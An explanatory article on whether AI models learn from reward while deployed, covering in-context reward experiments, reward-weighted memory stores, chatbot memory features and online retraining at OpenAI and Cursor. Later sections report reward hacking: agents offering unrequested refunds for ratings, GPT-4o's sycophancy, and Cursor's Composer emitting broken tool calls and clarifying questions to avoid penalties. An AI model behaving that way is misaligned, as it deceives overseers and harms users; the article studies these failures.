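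Having earlier attempts in the context improved performance on all three benchmarks, but the rewards made little difference. Even with flipped rewards, the model did much better than with an empty context, and only slightly worse than with true rewards on the programming problems. Random rewards and no rewards gave nearly the same improvement as true ones. On ScienceWorld, where scores varied by about 80 points, the model scored 0.76 points lower with true rewards than with random ones (95% confidence interval for the difference, −9.40 to 7.86). So the experiment rules out a large benefit from true rewards, but not a modest one.

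The researchers then tested six models on 30 problems from each programming benchmark, giving 360 problem-model pairs. This time, every condition used the same five attempts. In 213 pairs, the attempts with true rewards did not improve performance over an empty context. In another 133, they did, but no more than the attempts with random or flipped rewards. True rewards beat both the empty context and the random or flipped rewards in only 14 pairs.

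The figure of 14 makes rewards look less useful than the experiment can show. A pair counted as sensitive to reward only if it did strictly better with true rewards than with either random or flipped rewards. All ties therefore counted against reward, including those on problems that the model solved equally well in every condition. If rewards had no effect and ties never happened, true rewards would still come out on top by luck in about a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or 49. The actual number is far lower, so ties must have been common unless true rewards did harm. When Kwon and colleagues applied the same categories to the main experiment, half of the improvements on one programming benchmark counted as sensitive to reward.

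Another experiment avoids this problem by measuring how often the model reproduced an earlier attempt. The context contained ten attempts at a programming task, and the researchers sampled 500 new answers per condition. The table gives the percentage of new answers whose code had the same structure as the worst or the best of the ten attempts.

| What the context contained | Copies of the worst attempt | Copies of the best attempt |
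|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts, true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True rewards, with this attempt moved to the end | 3.2% | 13.2% |

When the attempts came with rewards, the model copied the best one more often and the worst one less often, as reinforcement learning would predict. But even with its low score attached, the model produced the worst attempt more than three times as often as when it had not received that attempt. When the researchers labelled every attempt a failure, or told the model to try something different, it still copied the attempts at nearly the same rate.

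The researchers also compared probabilities directly. Including the worst attempt without a reward raised the average log-probability of its tokens by 0.416, making each token about 1.5 times as likely on average. Adding a reward changed that increase by at most 0.058, or 14%. The reward's effect is larger when a true reward is compared with a flipped one instead of with no reward, at 0.114, or 27% of the same increase.

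Moving the best attempt to the end of the context had a much larger effect than any reward. Moving the worst attempt there had almost no effect, so position can't be the whole explanation. The model may have favoured the last attempt because its code was good or because its score was high. Flipping that attempt's score would have shown which, but Kwon and colleagues don't report that test. Their appendix gives somewhat different figures for some conditions, such as 14.9% instead of 13.2%, and 2.4% instead of 1.6% for the best attempt with a flipped reward. The effect of position is large with either set of figures, but the small effects of reward are less certain.

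Whether an attempt's content was correct mattered surprisingly little. Attempts with shuffled lines, or with an inserted error that stopped the code from running, helped about as much as intact ones. Attempts at a different problem roughly halved the score. Kwon and colleagues conclude that what looks like reinforcement learning is mostly ordinary in-context learning, in which examples show the model what kind of output to produce.

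### Why the results differ

Both groups used ScienceWorld, so the choice of benchmark can't fully explain their disagreement. They also tested different things. Song and colleagues showed that a procedure with rewards beats other procedures, while Kwon and colleagues showed that much of such a gain can remain after the rewards lose their meaning.

How much information the reward adds probably matters. In ScienceWorld, the game describes the result of every action, so a model can tell from the record what worked even without a score. In a programming problem, the task description specifies what the code should do. In a bandit problem, only the rewards distinguish the arms. The hidden abstracts were similar, and the rewards seem to have helped a lot there.

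The form of the reward can also matter. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success", the model did noticeably worse with flipped rewards than with true ones. A user who types "2 out of 10" may therefore influence the next answer less than one who types "mostly wrong". Kwon and colleagues limit their conclusions to contexts that contain the attempts themselves. When they replaced the attempts with written lessons, as Reflexion does, the model did about as well on ScienceWorld as it had with true rewards, and on programming problems it no longer copied earlier attempts more often than it would have without any record of them.

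Size is another possible reason. The KAIST study tested open models with between 4 and 9 billion weights and small or mid-range commercial models such as GPT-5 mini. The researchers tested no model with more than 100 billion weights, and neither group tested the strongest models of late 2026. Results from Demircan and colleagues suggest that size can be decisive. They gave Llama 3 70B a task in which it chose left or right twice and received a reward after the second choice. Over 30 rounds, the model earned significantly more than chance and often found the best route. The 8-billion-weight version stayed roughly at chance.

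Even the larger model had help from the researchers, who chose its actions at random in the first seven rounds so that the context would contain a range of outcomes. According to Song and colleagues, language models in earlier bandit studies often needed similar help too, and still did worse than standard bandit algorithms. One reason is that a model that tends to copy the attempts in its context will not find out much about the arm it hasn't tried.

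### Prediction errors inside the model

Reward scores in a conversation can affect processing inside the model. In the creative writing task, Song and colleagues randomly assigned rewards of 1 or 10 to earlier passages and measured how much attention Qwen3-32B gave to each passage. Attention varied with the reward in 597 of 2,048 attention heads, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Some of these heads gave more attention to high-reward passages, and a larger number gave more to low-reward ones. This test doesn't show that the scores improve the writing.

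Demircan and colleagues looked for something more specific. Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the temporal difference error, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than predicted:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

$Q(s, a)$ is the predicted value of action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the reward, and the middle term is the value of the best action in the next situation, scaled down by a factor $\gamma$ because it lies in the future. If the prediction was 0.3 and the final choice earns a reward of 1, the error is 0.7. The algorithm then moves its prediction part of the way towards the result. With a step size of 0.5, the new prediction is 0.65.

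The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into separate features. In the 34th of Llama's 80 layers, they found a feature whose strength correlated at 0.58 with the temporal difference error of a standard algorithm. Like the error, the feature jumped when the model received an unexpected reward. When the researchers set the feature to zero while the model made its choices, Llama earned significantly less, and its choices became less like those of the standard algorithm. Setting an unrelated feature in the same layer to zero did not have this effect on its choices.

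In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of simple learning agents on a grid. Its predictions were better with the true rewards in the context than with random ones, even though the moves were identical. Kwon and colleagues used nearly the same control and found the opposite. The Llama test used a larger model and a task where the moves depended on the rewards.

The researchers also found prediction-error features in a third task, where the model predicted the next item in a sequence and there were no rewards. These features followed errors in predicting items, and switching off the strongest one reduced the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. A prediction-error feature is therefore evidence of a certain kind of calculation, and it doesn't imply that the model wants reward. The study's limits are that it covers a single family of models, the autoencoders were specific to each task, and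 the standard algorithm did not match Llama's behaviour perfectly.

*From Memories to Maps* (2025) found another effect of reward, in a transformer trained for in-context reinforcement learning. As the model explored a simulated space, its activations came to represent the locations in that space. The rewarded location's representation was sometimes further from the others than when the researchers set every reward to zero.

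### What happens when the session ends

Reward can change a model's later output within a session by changing the stored context. The effect can be close to zero in small language models given numerical scores, but networks trained to learn this way can perform as well as the best bandit algorithms.

The context window limits how much a session can hold. When Song and colleagues kept only the last three attempts in the context, performance dropped. Kwon and colleagues kept all the attempts at a programming problem in a file but put only ten of them, chosen at random, into each prompt. A low score on an attempt outside those ten has no effect on the next answer. Compaction can also remove a score from the context.

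Because the weights stay the same, all of this learning depends on the context. Copying the full transcript into a new session with the same model and settings gives the same probabilities for the next answer. Changing a 2 to a 9 in the transcript changes what the model has "learned", even though no answer received a 9. If the context is empty, the policy is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ again, as it was before the first reward. Wang and colleagues used this when they cleared their network's hidden state before each new bandit. The network could strongly favour arm A after 100 pulls and then start the next bandit with no information about either arm.

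## What can memory carry from one session to the next?

A memory store can keep some information from a session after the context is gone. The stores in today's chatbots mostly hold facts about the user. Some research systems also save lessons from earlier attempts at a task, and a few give each memory a number that they update whenever a reward arrives.

### How a memory gets back into the context

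Suppose Alex tells a chatbot about working on machine learning, then returns a week later and asks which conferences to attend. The chatbot can use the earlier information only if software saved it, retrieves it and adds it to the context.

Alex can add a fact to memory by typing it into a settings page, or the model can save a note during the chat by calling a tool. A separate program can also summarise old conversations and store the summaries.

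Finding the note is harder, because it may not contain the word "conferences". Many systems therefore use an embedding model, a network that turns a piece of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the vectors are (4, 3) for Alex's question, (3, 4) for the note about machine learning, and (−3, 4) for a note that Alex is vegetarian. Each vector has length 5, so the question's similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 to the machine learning note and (−12 + 12)/25 = 0 to the diet note.

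The software copies the text of the closest notes into the context, and the model processes it like any other text. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the store is small, the software can skip the search and insert everything at the start of each session.

This procedure does not use reward. If two notes match the question equally well, it is equally likely to retrieve either one, even if one has led to ten good answers and the other to ten bad ones.

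### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), the model saved these only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which reviews past chats and writes memories without a user's request. A more capable version, released in June 2026, also revises old notes, so after the trip "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

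OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources ChatGPT may use. ChatGPT searches them only when they seem likely to improve a reply. Users can correct the summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and some can switch back to the older list of saved facts. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

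Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. An older version of Claude's memory, which some business customers still have, rebuilds a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours and adds it to each new conversation. In the current version, Claude saves separate topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation includes the new date. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the saved topics as a list of short files that the user can edit or delete. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats using RAG, and the search appears in the conversation as a tool call.

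Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how users can save facts such as "Remember that I don't own a car". Gemini can also personalise its answers using past chats and connected apps, including Gmail and Google Photos. In June 2026, 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* reported that Gemini's voice mode could now use these memories. Google's help pages don't mention a background process like dreaming.

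The three companies' documentation doesn't describe saving a rating or reward score with a memory. OpenAI writes that a model "is then rewarded" for using the right facts about a user, but this refers to scoring in a test of the memory system. The closest thing to reward in the products is an option in ChatGPT to mark a source as relevant or not relevant. The help page doesn't explain what these marks do, but they would act as a reward for retrieval if OpenAI used them to decide which sources to use in later chats.

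A user's approval or disapproval can still enter memory as text. Claude remembers communication preferences, so a complaint about a long answer could become a note that the user likes short ones. The note would work as an instruction in later sessions, as the complaint did in the original one.

### Lessons from success and failure

In some research systems, the outcome of a task determines what the software writes to memory. The best-known early example is Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), whose written reflections carry over only to later attempts at the same task.

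Later systems keep such lessons for other tasks. *MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MemP that turns records of past attempts into step-by-step instructions, which it can later correct or retire. The paper's own system condenses a record into a script of three to five steps, and also saves a reflection when an attempt has failed.

Reward affects a store of lessons when the agent writes a new one. An agent that failed because it edited the wrong file may save the advice to check the path first, which can help for months. But a lesson can be wrong, or correct but useless for most of the tasks in which the agent retrieves it. Detecting either problem requires a record of what happened each time the agent used the lesson.

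### Values that reward updates

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, built a store that keeps such a record as a single number. Each memory has three parts:

- The intent is the vector of the request that the agent was dealing with.
- The experience is a text account of what the agent did.
- The utility, written $Q$, is an estimate of how much reward the agent will get if it uses this experience for a similar request.

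MemRL combines a fixed language model with stored values. Liao and colleagues mention an earlier system, REMEMBERER, which did so in 2023, but MemRL's design is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

When a request arrives, the software retrieves memories in two phases. It first selects the memories whose intents are most similar to the request, leaving out any below a minimum similarity. If none qualifies, the model works without memory. In the second phase, the software ranks the selected memories by a score that combines similarity and value:

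$$\text{score} = (1 - \lambda)\,\widehat{\text{sim}} + \lambda\,\widehat{Q}$$

The hats mean that the software has put both quantities on the same scale by subtracting the average across the selected memories and dividing by the standard deviation. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the value counts, and Zhang and colleagues got the best results with $\lambda = 0.5$. With similarity alone, the software couldn't filter out memories that looked relevant but didn't help, and with value alone, it chose memories that didn't fit the request.

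Here is an invented example with $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Memory | Similarity to the request | Value $Q$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.61 |

If there is room for one memory, ordinary retrieval would insert A, but MemRL inserts B.

The model then attempts the task, and the environment returns a reward, such as 1 if the code runs and 0 if it doesn't. The software updates the value of every memory that it inserted:

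$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

This is the temporal difference update without the term for future value. The brackets contain the prediction error, and $\alpha$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and a starting value of 0, two successes followed by a failure give

$$0 + 0.3\,(1 - 0) = 0.30$$
$$0.30 + 0.3\,(1 - 0.30) = 0.51$$
$$0.51 + 0.3\,(0 - 0.51) = 0.357$$

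The memory has led to success two times out of three, but its value is 0.357 because it started at 0 and recent rewards count more. The same rewards in the order 0, 1, 1 would have given 0.51. The value also keeps fluctuating, though Zhang and colleagues prove that its variance eventually stays within $\alpha/(2 - \alpha)$ times the variance of the reward. If a memory works half the time and $\alpha = 0.3$, its value would fluctuate around 0.5 with a standard deviation of up to about 0.21.

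Finally, a language model summarises the attempt, and the software saves the summary as a new memory with a starting value.

These values can change what the agent does in later sessions. In the table, three failures in a row would lower B's value from 0.50 to about 0.17. If nothing else in the store had changed, the software would then insert A for the same request. The model would get a different context and might give a different answer, even if the next session were a month later. $Q$ is therefore a reward-driven state, meaning a stored condition of the system that reward has changed and that changes later behaviour.

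Because the software does the arithmetic, this can work even with a model that makes little use of scores in its context, like the smaller models that Kwon and colleagues tested. The model only has to use the experience that the software chose.

### How much the values help

Zhang and colleagues ran MemRL and several other systems through the same tasks ten times. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each system solved at least once. For the column without memory, the model made ten independent attempts at each task.

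| Tasks | No memory | MemP | MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 57.7% | 60.2% | 62.7% |
| Operating system | 75.6% | 74.2% | 80.4% |
| Database | 92.8% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| Household tasks in a text game | 92.8% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Expert-level exam questions | 52.4% | 57.0% | 60.6% |
| Average | 74.3% | 76.0% | 79.8% |

MemRL beat MemP, the strongest of the other systems, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Its lead in the text game looks large partly because MemP did badly there. Another memory system, Mem0, solved 96.9% of those tasks.

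Success on the tenth pass better shows how good each system had become. It averaged 77.2% for MemRL, 73.6% for MemP and 63.1% for a model without memory. If MemP is a fair example of stored lessons without learned values, most of MemRL's improvement over the model without memory came from the lessons, and the rest from the values.

The agent's success rate rose from 21.5% when it used memories in the lowest range of values to 88.1% when it used those in the highest. About 12% of the memories in the highest range came from failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues think these were near misses that contained useful guidance, which would have been left out if only successes were stored.

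They also tested a version of MemRL that could use feedback only from the same task, which they regard as equivalent to Reflexion. It solved 76.1% of tasks on average, compared with 79.8% for the full system. The two scored almost the same on the exam questions, because those questions had little in common and experience with one rarely helped with another.

Repeating the same tasks ten times favours memory, since an agent can save a solution and find it again. Zhang and colleagues also tested the systems on new tasks, with no further changes allowed to the memory store. MemRL solved 79.4% of these tasks on average, MemP 76.6% and a model without memory 70.9%. Rewards no longer changed the values, but those from the earlier tasks still affected which memories the software chose.

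A later comparison by Liao and colleagues, largely the same team, was less favourable to MemRL. It used five sets of programming, data and office tasks, mostly with newer models. On tasks that the systems had not practised, MemRL averaged 53.2% and MemP 53.7%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, MemRL correctly answered 97% of the practice questions on its last pass through them and 61% of new ones. The model got 47.5% of the new questions right without memory, so memory helped, but much of the 97% must have come from having had the same questions before.

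MemQ, the system that Liao and colleagues built, changes how the reward is shared out. In MemRL, a reward affects only the memories in the context at the time. But an old memory may be valuable mainly because it helped the agent to produce a better one. Suppose memory A was in the context when the agent created B, and B was there when it created C. If C now leads to success, MemRL raises the value of C alone. MemQ keeps a record of which memories contributed to which, and passes part of the prediction error back along the chain. A memory $d$ steps back gets a share of

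$$(\gamma\lambda)^d$$

where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are settings between 0 and 1 (this $\lambda$ is not the weight in MemRL's score). With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, B gets 45% of the change that C's error would have produced on its own, and A about 20%. MemQ also counts part of the new memory's estimated value towards the reward of the memories that helped to create it.

On new tasks, MemQ averaged 56.2%, 2.5 points more than MemP. On the last pass through the practice tasks, it reached 71.5%, compared with 67.3% for MemRL. When the researchers stopped passing errors back along the chain, success on new programming problems fell by 8.6 points. On new questions from three multiple-choice sets, MemQ beat the next-best system by less than one point, perhaps because a procedure learned on one question is seldom useful for another.

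Another MemQ experiment isolates the effect of the values better than a comparison between different systems can. MemQ solved 42.9% of new programming problems when it ranked memories by similarity alone, 45.7% when it used values alone and 51.4% when it combined them. Results for the full system varied by about three points between runs, so the advantage of combining similarity and values is fairly clear, but the difference between using either one alone is not.

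Neither system can identify which of several memories in the context contributed to the result. If the software inserts one useful memory and two useless ones, MemRL moves the values of all three towards the same reward. The values of the useless ones fall only if they later appear in attempts that fail. Both systems also need a reward for every task. A program can supply one by running code, but in an ordinary conversation the system would have to rely on users' ratings, which can reward the wrong thing.

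### When high ratings teach the wrong lesson

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service agent that stores its past actions along with customers' ratings. Customers who got refunds gave high ratings, so the agent starts offering refunds to people who haven't asked for one. The ratings go up and the company loses money. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking.

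They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance to measure how often this happens. Each case had a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In one, the feedback in the history favoured reassuring patients and suggesting deep breathing. The new patient had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and breathing exercises.

The researchers tested seven models. In more than 60% of cases, several leading ones, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose an action that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or the business. GPT-5 did this least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. Without the history, no model ever did.

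The control without memory shows that the histories caused the harmful choices, but it can't isolate the effect of the ratings because the researchers removed the example actions and the ratings together. Models often copy earlier attempts in their context regardless of the scores attached, so testing the same histories with reversed ratings would have helped separate the two effects. The researchers also wrote the histories by hand to make a harmful shortcut look successful. The 60% figure therefore measures how models respond to misleading records, which real agents may store much less often.

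In a smaller experiment, Shao and colleagues let the memory store grow by itself over 100 simulated rounds of customer service. They gave the agent, based on Qwen2.5-72B, ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. The simulation covered one model and one type of work, so it can't show how common such sudden changes are. But it does show that a single rewarded action can be enough to cause one, because the software can retrieve the record of that action for every similar request that follows.

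Lessons from harmless work can also cause problems. After a coding agent saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The researchers suspect that agents rely on past experience without thinking critically about it. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. The same approach reduced the average rate of harmful choices in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%.

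In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of feedback more directly. They gave nine models memory stores that mixed correct and misleading memories, then asked three related questions in a row on subjects such as health and finance. After each question, the software added the model's answer to the store. In one condition, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious advice.

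In the first round, before any feedback, the models gave unsafe answers to 76% of the questions on average. In the third round, the figure was 75% without feedback and 86% with the biased feedback. Both conditions used the same questions and the same starting stores, so the feedback caused the difference of about ten points, either directly or through the answers it encouraged. The first-round figure was high because the researchers had planted misleading memories in the stores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave unsafe answers to 67% of the first-round questions with the store and 27% without it.

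Xie and colleagues also gave the models office tasks, such as sharing files. Unsafe actions increased from round to round there too, but they increased just as much when the researchers removed the memory from two of the models. The later tasks may have been harder to do safely, so the increase on these tasks is poor evidence about memory.

The effect of feedback also depends on the memory software. With A-MEM, a system that organises its notes in a more structured way, biased feedback raised Gemini's rate of unsafe answers in the third round from 57% to 71% but made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B. Models gave far fewer unsafe answers when they had tools to correct their memories and search the web. With biased feedback and the simpler store, these tools reduced Gemini's third-round rate from 80% to 30%.

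### Is the learner the model or the whole system?

The refund agent's behaviour changed, but its language model had the same weights throughout. Zhang and colleagues write the behaviour of such an agent as

$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{m \in M} \mu(m \mid s, M)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, m)$$

Here $s$ is the request, $M$ is the memory store and $a$ is the agent's answer. The first factor, $\mu$, is the probability that the software retrieves memory $m$. The second is the probability that the language model gives answer $a$ when $m$ is in its context. Reward changes the store, and therefore the retrieval probabilities, but not the second factor.

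The main argument for saying that the model learns nothing is that the agent goes back to its original behavior if the company empties the memory store. In their mathematics, Liao and colleagues treat the fixed language model as part of the environment, and only the choice of memories improves. On their account, the learner is a small piece of software that chooses text for the model to process.

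Shao and colleagues instead define an agent as a language model together with its memory, tools and workflow, and count a change to any of these as a change to the agent. This is closer to the view of a customer, who deals with the whole system and can't tell whether a new behavior comes from the weights or from a file. It also fits the general test for learning from reward during use, which allows what reward changes to be stored outside the neural network.

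An online shop that sorts its products by customer ratings would also pass this test, so one could object that the test makes learning from reward too easy. But as with Aurora's draft model, learning from reward doesn't imply wanting it. The values in MemRL also have no effect between tasks, unless something such as a timer starts a new session.

A better objection is that dividing the system into a fixed model and a learning store understates what the model does. The seven models tested by Shao and colleagues received the same histories but took the harmful shortcut at different rates, so the tendency to follow well-rated examples depends partly on the weights. In MemRL and MemQ, a language model also writes the new memories, so what it writes affects what the system can learn. The refund habit requires both the rewarded example in the store and a model that tends to follow it.

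It is better to test the whole system, including its memory, when asking whether reward during use changes later behaviour. Someone who tested only the language model would find it unchanged and miss the refunds. But whether the habit is stored in memory or in the weights still matters to a company that wants to fix it. An engineer can read the stored histories and delete the one with the unreasonable refund. If training had put the same habit into the weights, there would be no single record to delete.

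## Do companies retrain deployed models on users' reactions?

A company can also update a model's weights by collecting users' ratings and training a new version on them. This usually takes months, but Cursor, which makes a code editor, has done it in about five hours.

### From a thumbs-up to a training run

When a user gives a ChatGPT answer a thumbs-up, the application saves the click along with the conversation. OpenAI may later remove personal details and use the conversation in a training run, which produces a new checkpoint for staff to test and release.

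OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reserve the right to do this with chats from personal accounts. The table compares the rules in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Product | Ordinary chats | Chats that the user rates | Link to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI may train on them unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | OpenAI tries to reduce personal information in the training data |
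| Claude | Anthropic may train on them if the user's settings allow it | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it | Anthropic separates the rating from the user's ID and doesn't combine it with their other chats |
| Gemini | Google may train on them while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Google may use the rating and the last 24 hours of chats, even with the setting off | Google disconnects reviewed data from the account and keeps it for up to three years |

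Anthropic presents training on user data as the user's choice, but since September 2025 users who don't want it have had to turn it off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Business customers get different terms. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on their data unless they opt in.

These policies also allow training that doesn't use reward. For example, Google's human reviewers suggest better responses to some chats, and a model can learn by imitating those responses. Another example is Grok 4.5, which Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI released in July 2026 after acquiring Cursor, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the model's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which recorded how programmers and AI agents work with code. But the reinforcement learning that Cursor describes used specially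 built problems with their own checks, not users' reactions. Permission to train on chats is therefore weak evidence that a company turns thumbs-up clicks into reward.

### New weights under an old name

Anthropic's promise not to change the weights behind a model name applies to exact model IDs. Some of its older models also have a shorter alias, which Anthropic points to the most recent version. Google tells developers that its stable models "usually don't change", while a name ending in "latest" moves to each new release after two weeks' notice. OpenAI also has a moving name, "chat-latest", which was pointed to GPT-5.5 when that model replaced GPT-5.3 in ChatGPT, according to CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*.

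In a chat app, a model's name can be even less tied to one set of weights. In GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT, OpenAI trained and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness under the same name. In August 2026, OpenAI announced "the new GPT‑5.6 Sol", another update under an existing name. So a user who notices that a familiar model has changed since last month may be right that its weights are different. But the change came from a new checkpoint, and it would have happened even if that user had never rated an answer.

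### What thumbs-up data did to GPT-4o

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 came out of this slow process. OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, the company added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

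Invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal gets 90% of the weight, the frank answer wins:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.77 \qquad 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.63$$

With equal weights, the frank answer totals 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training now favours flattery, even though the answers and the primary signal have not changed.

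OpenAI's explanation became more cautious over a few days. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account, OpenAI called its findings an early assessment and added that the update had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and that any of these changes may have contributed. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from that data.

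OpenAI also measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, in its user comparison before the release. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it followed the users' reactions over the testers' concerns.

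OpenAI's first fix was to change the system prompt, late on the Sunday after the release. This left the weights unchanged but reduced the problem quickly, because the system prompt goes into every context. The company then began restoring the old version.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor's first fast loop was for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor gets many clear reactions.

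Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the user will accept, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

So a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. Training on this reward pushes the model to show a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above 25% and otherwise show nothing. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further ones elsewhere in the code.

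A separate filter could do a similar job. An outside analysis in 2022 found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, calculated a score from 11 features of the situation and skipped the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor chose to train the Tab model itself, using a policy gradient.

Cursor's training loop has to be fast because the policy gradient needs samples from the model it is updating. After one update, the old suggestions come from an earlier version of the model, so Cursor has to deploy each new checkpoint to users to get fresh data. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

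The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79, of which users would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. Almost all of the gain came from holding back bad suggestions, which is useful to a programmer but doesn't mean the model writes better code.

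### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's model for longer jobs, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. Training such a model usually involves simulated programming environments. A simulated computer can be very close to the real thing, but a simulated user can't, and this was Cursor's reason for training on real ones. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described the loop:

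1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. One round collects billions of tokens of interactions.
2. Cursor's servers turn those responses into rewards.
3. The training software calculates a change to all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If nothing has become significantly worse, the new checkpoint goes to users and the next round begins.

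The whole process took about five hours, so Cursor could release several checkpoints in a day. Users typically reacted within an hour of an edit.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. With the loop, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and replies arrived 10.3% faster. These gains are small but plausible, but Cursor doesn't give sample sizes or margins of error. Whether users keep an edit is also close to the kind of reaction the loop can reward, so the figures are better evidence that users' reactions changed the model than that its code improved.

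The same post has more convincing evidence that the reward was changing behaviour, because in two cases the changes were ones Cursor didn't want.

At first, Cursor threw out any example in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer began to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. The toy model with two answers shows how training can encourage a behavior it never rewards. Let A be an honest attempt at a hard task and B a broken tool call, each with a probability of 50%. When the model samples A and fails, an advantage of −0.5 lowers A's logit by 0.25 and raises B's by 0.25, which raises B's probability to 62%. When it samples B, the software discards the example, so neither probability changes. While A keeps failing, B can only become more likely. Cursor describes the broken calls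 as deliberate, but these updates can produce them without any plan on the model's part. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

The other exploit was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write, so it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some clarifying questions are useful. But while Tab's reward has a point at which showing a suggestion becomes better than showing nothing, a quirk in Composer's reward meant that the incentive to put off editing never reversed. The share of replies with edits would have kept falling if Cursor hadn't noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

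Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, since a person who needs working code will object to a cheat that a simulation would miss. This is true of cheats that annoy people. Users' objections didn't help with GPT-4o, which users in the trial seemed to like. Cursor credits its own monitoring, rather than user complaints, with catching the problem with clarifying questions.

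It isn't clear whether the five-hour loop is still running. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, covers harder synthetic tasks and a new way of training on written hints, but doesn't mention the loop.

### The GPT-5 router and Grok

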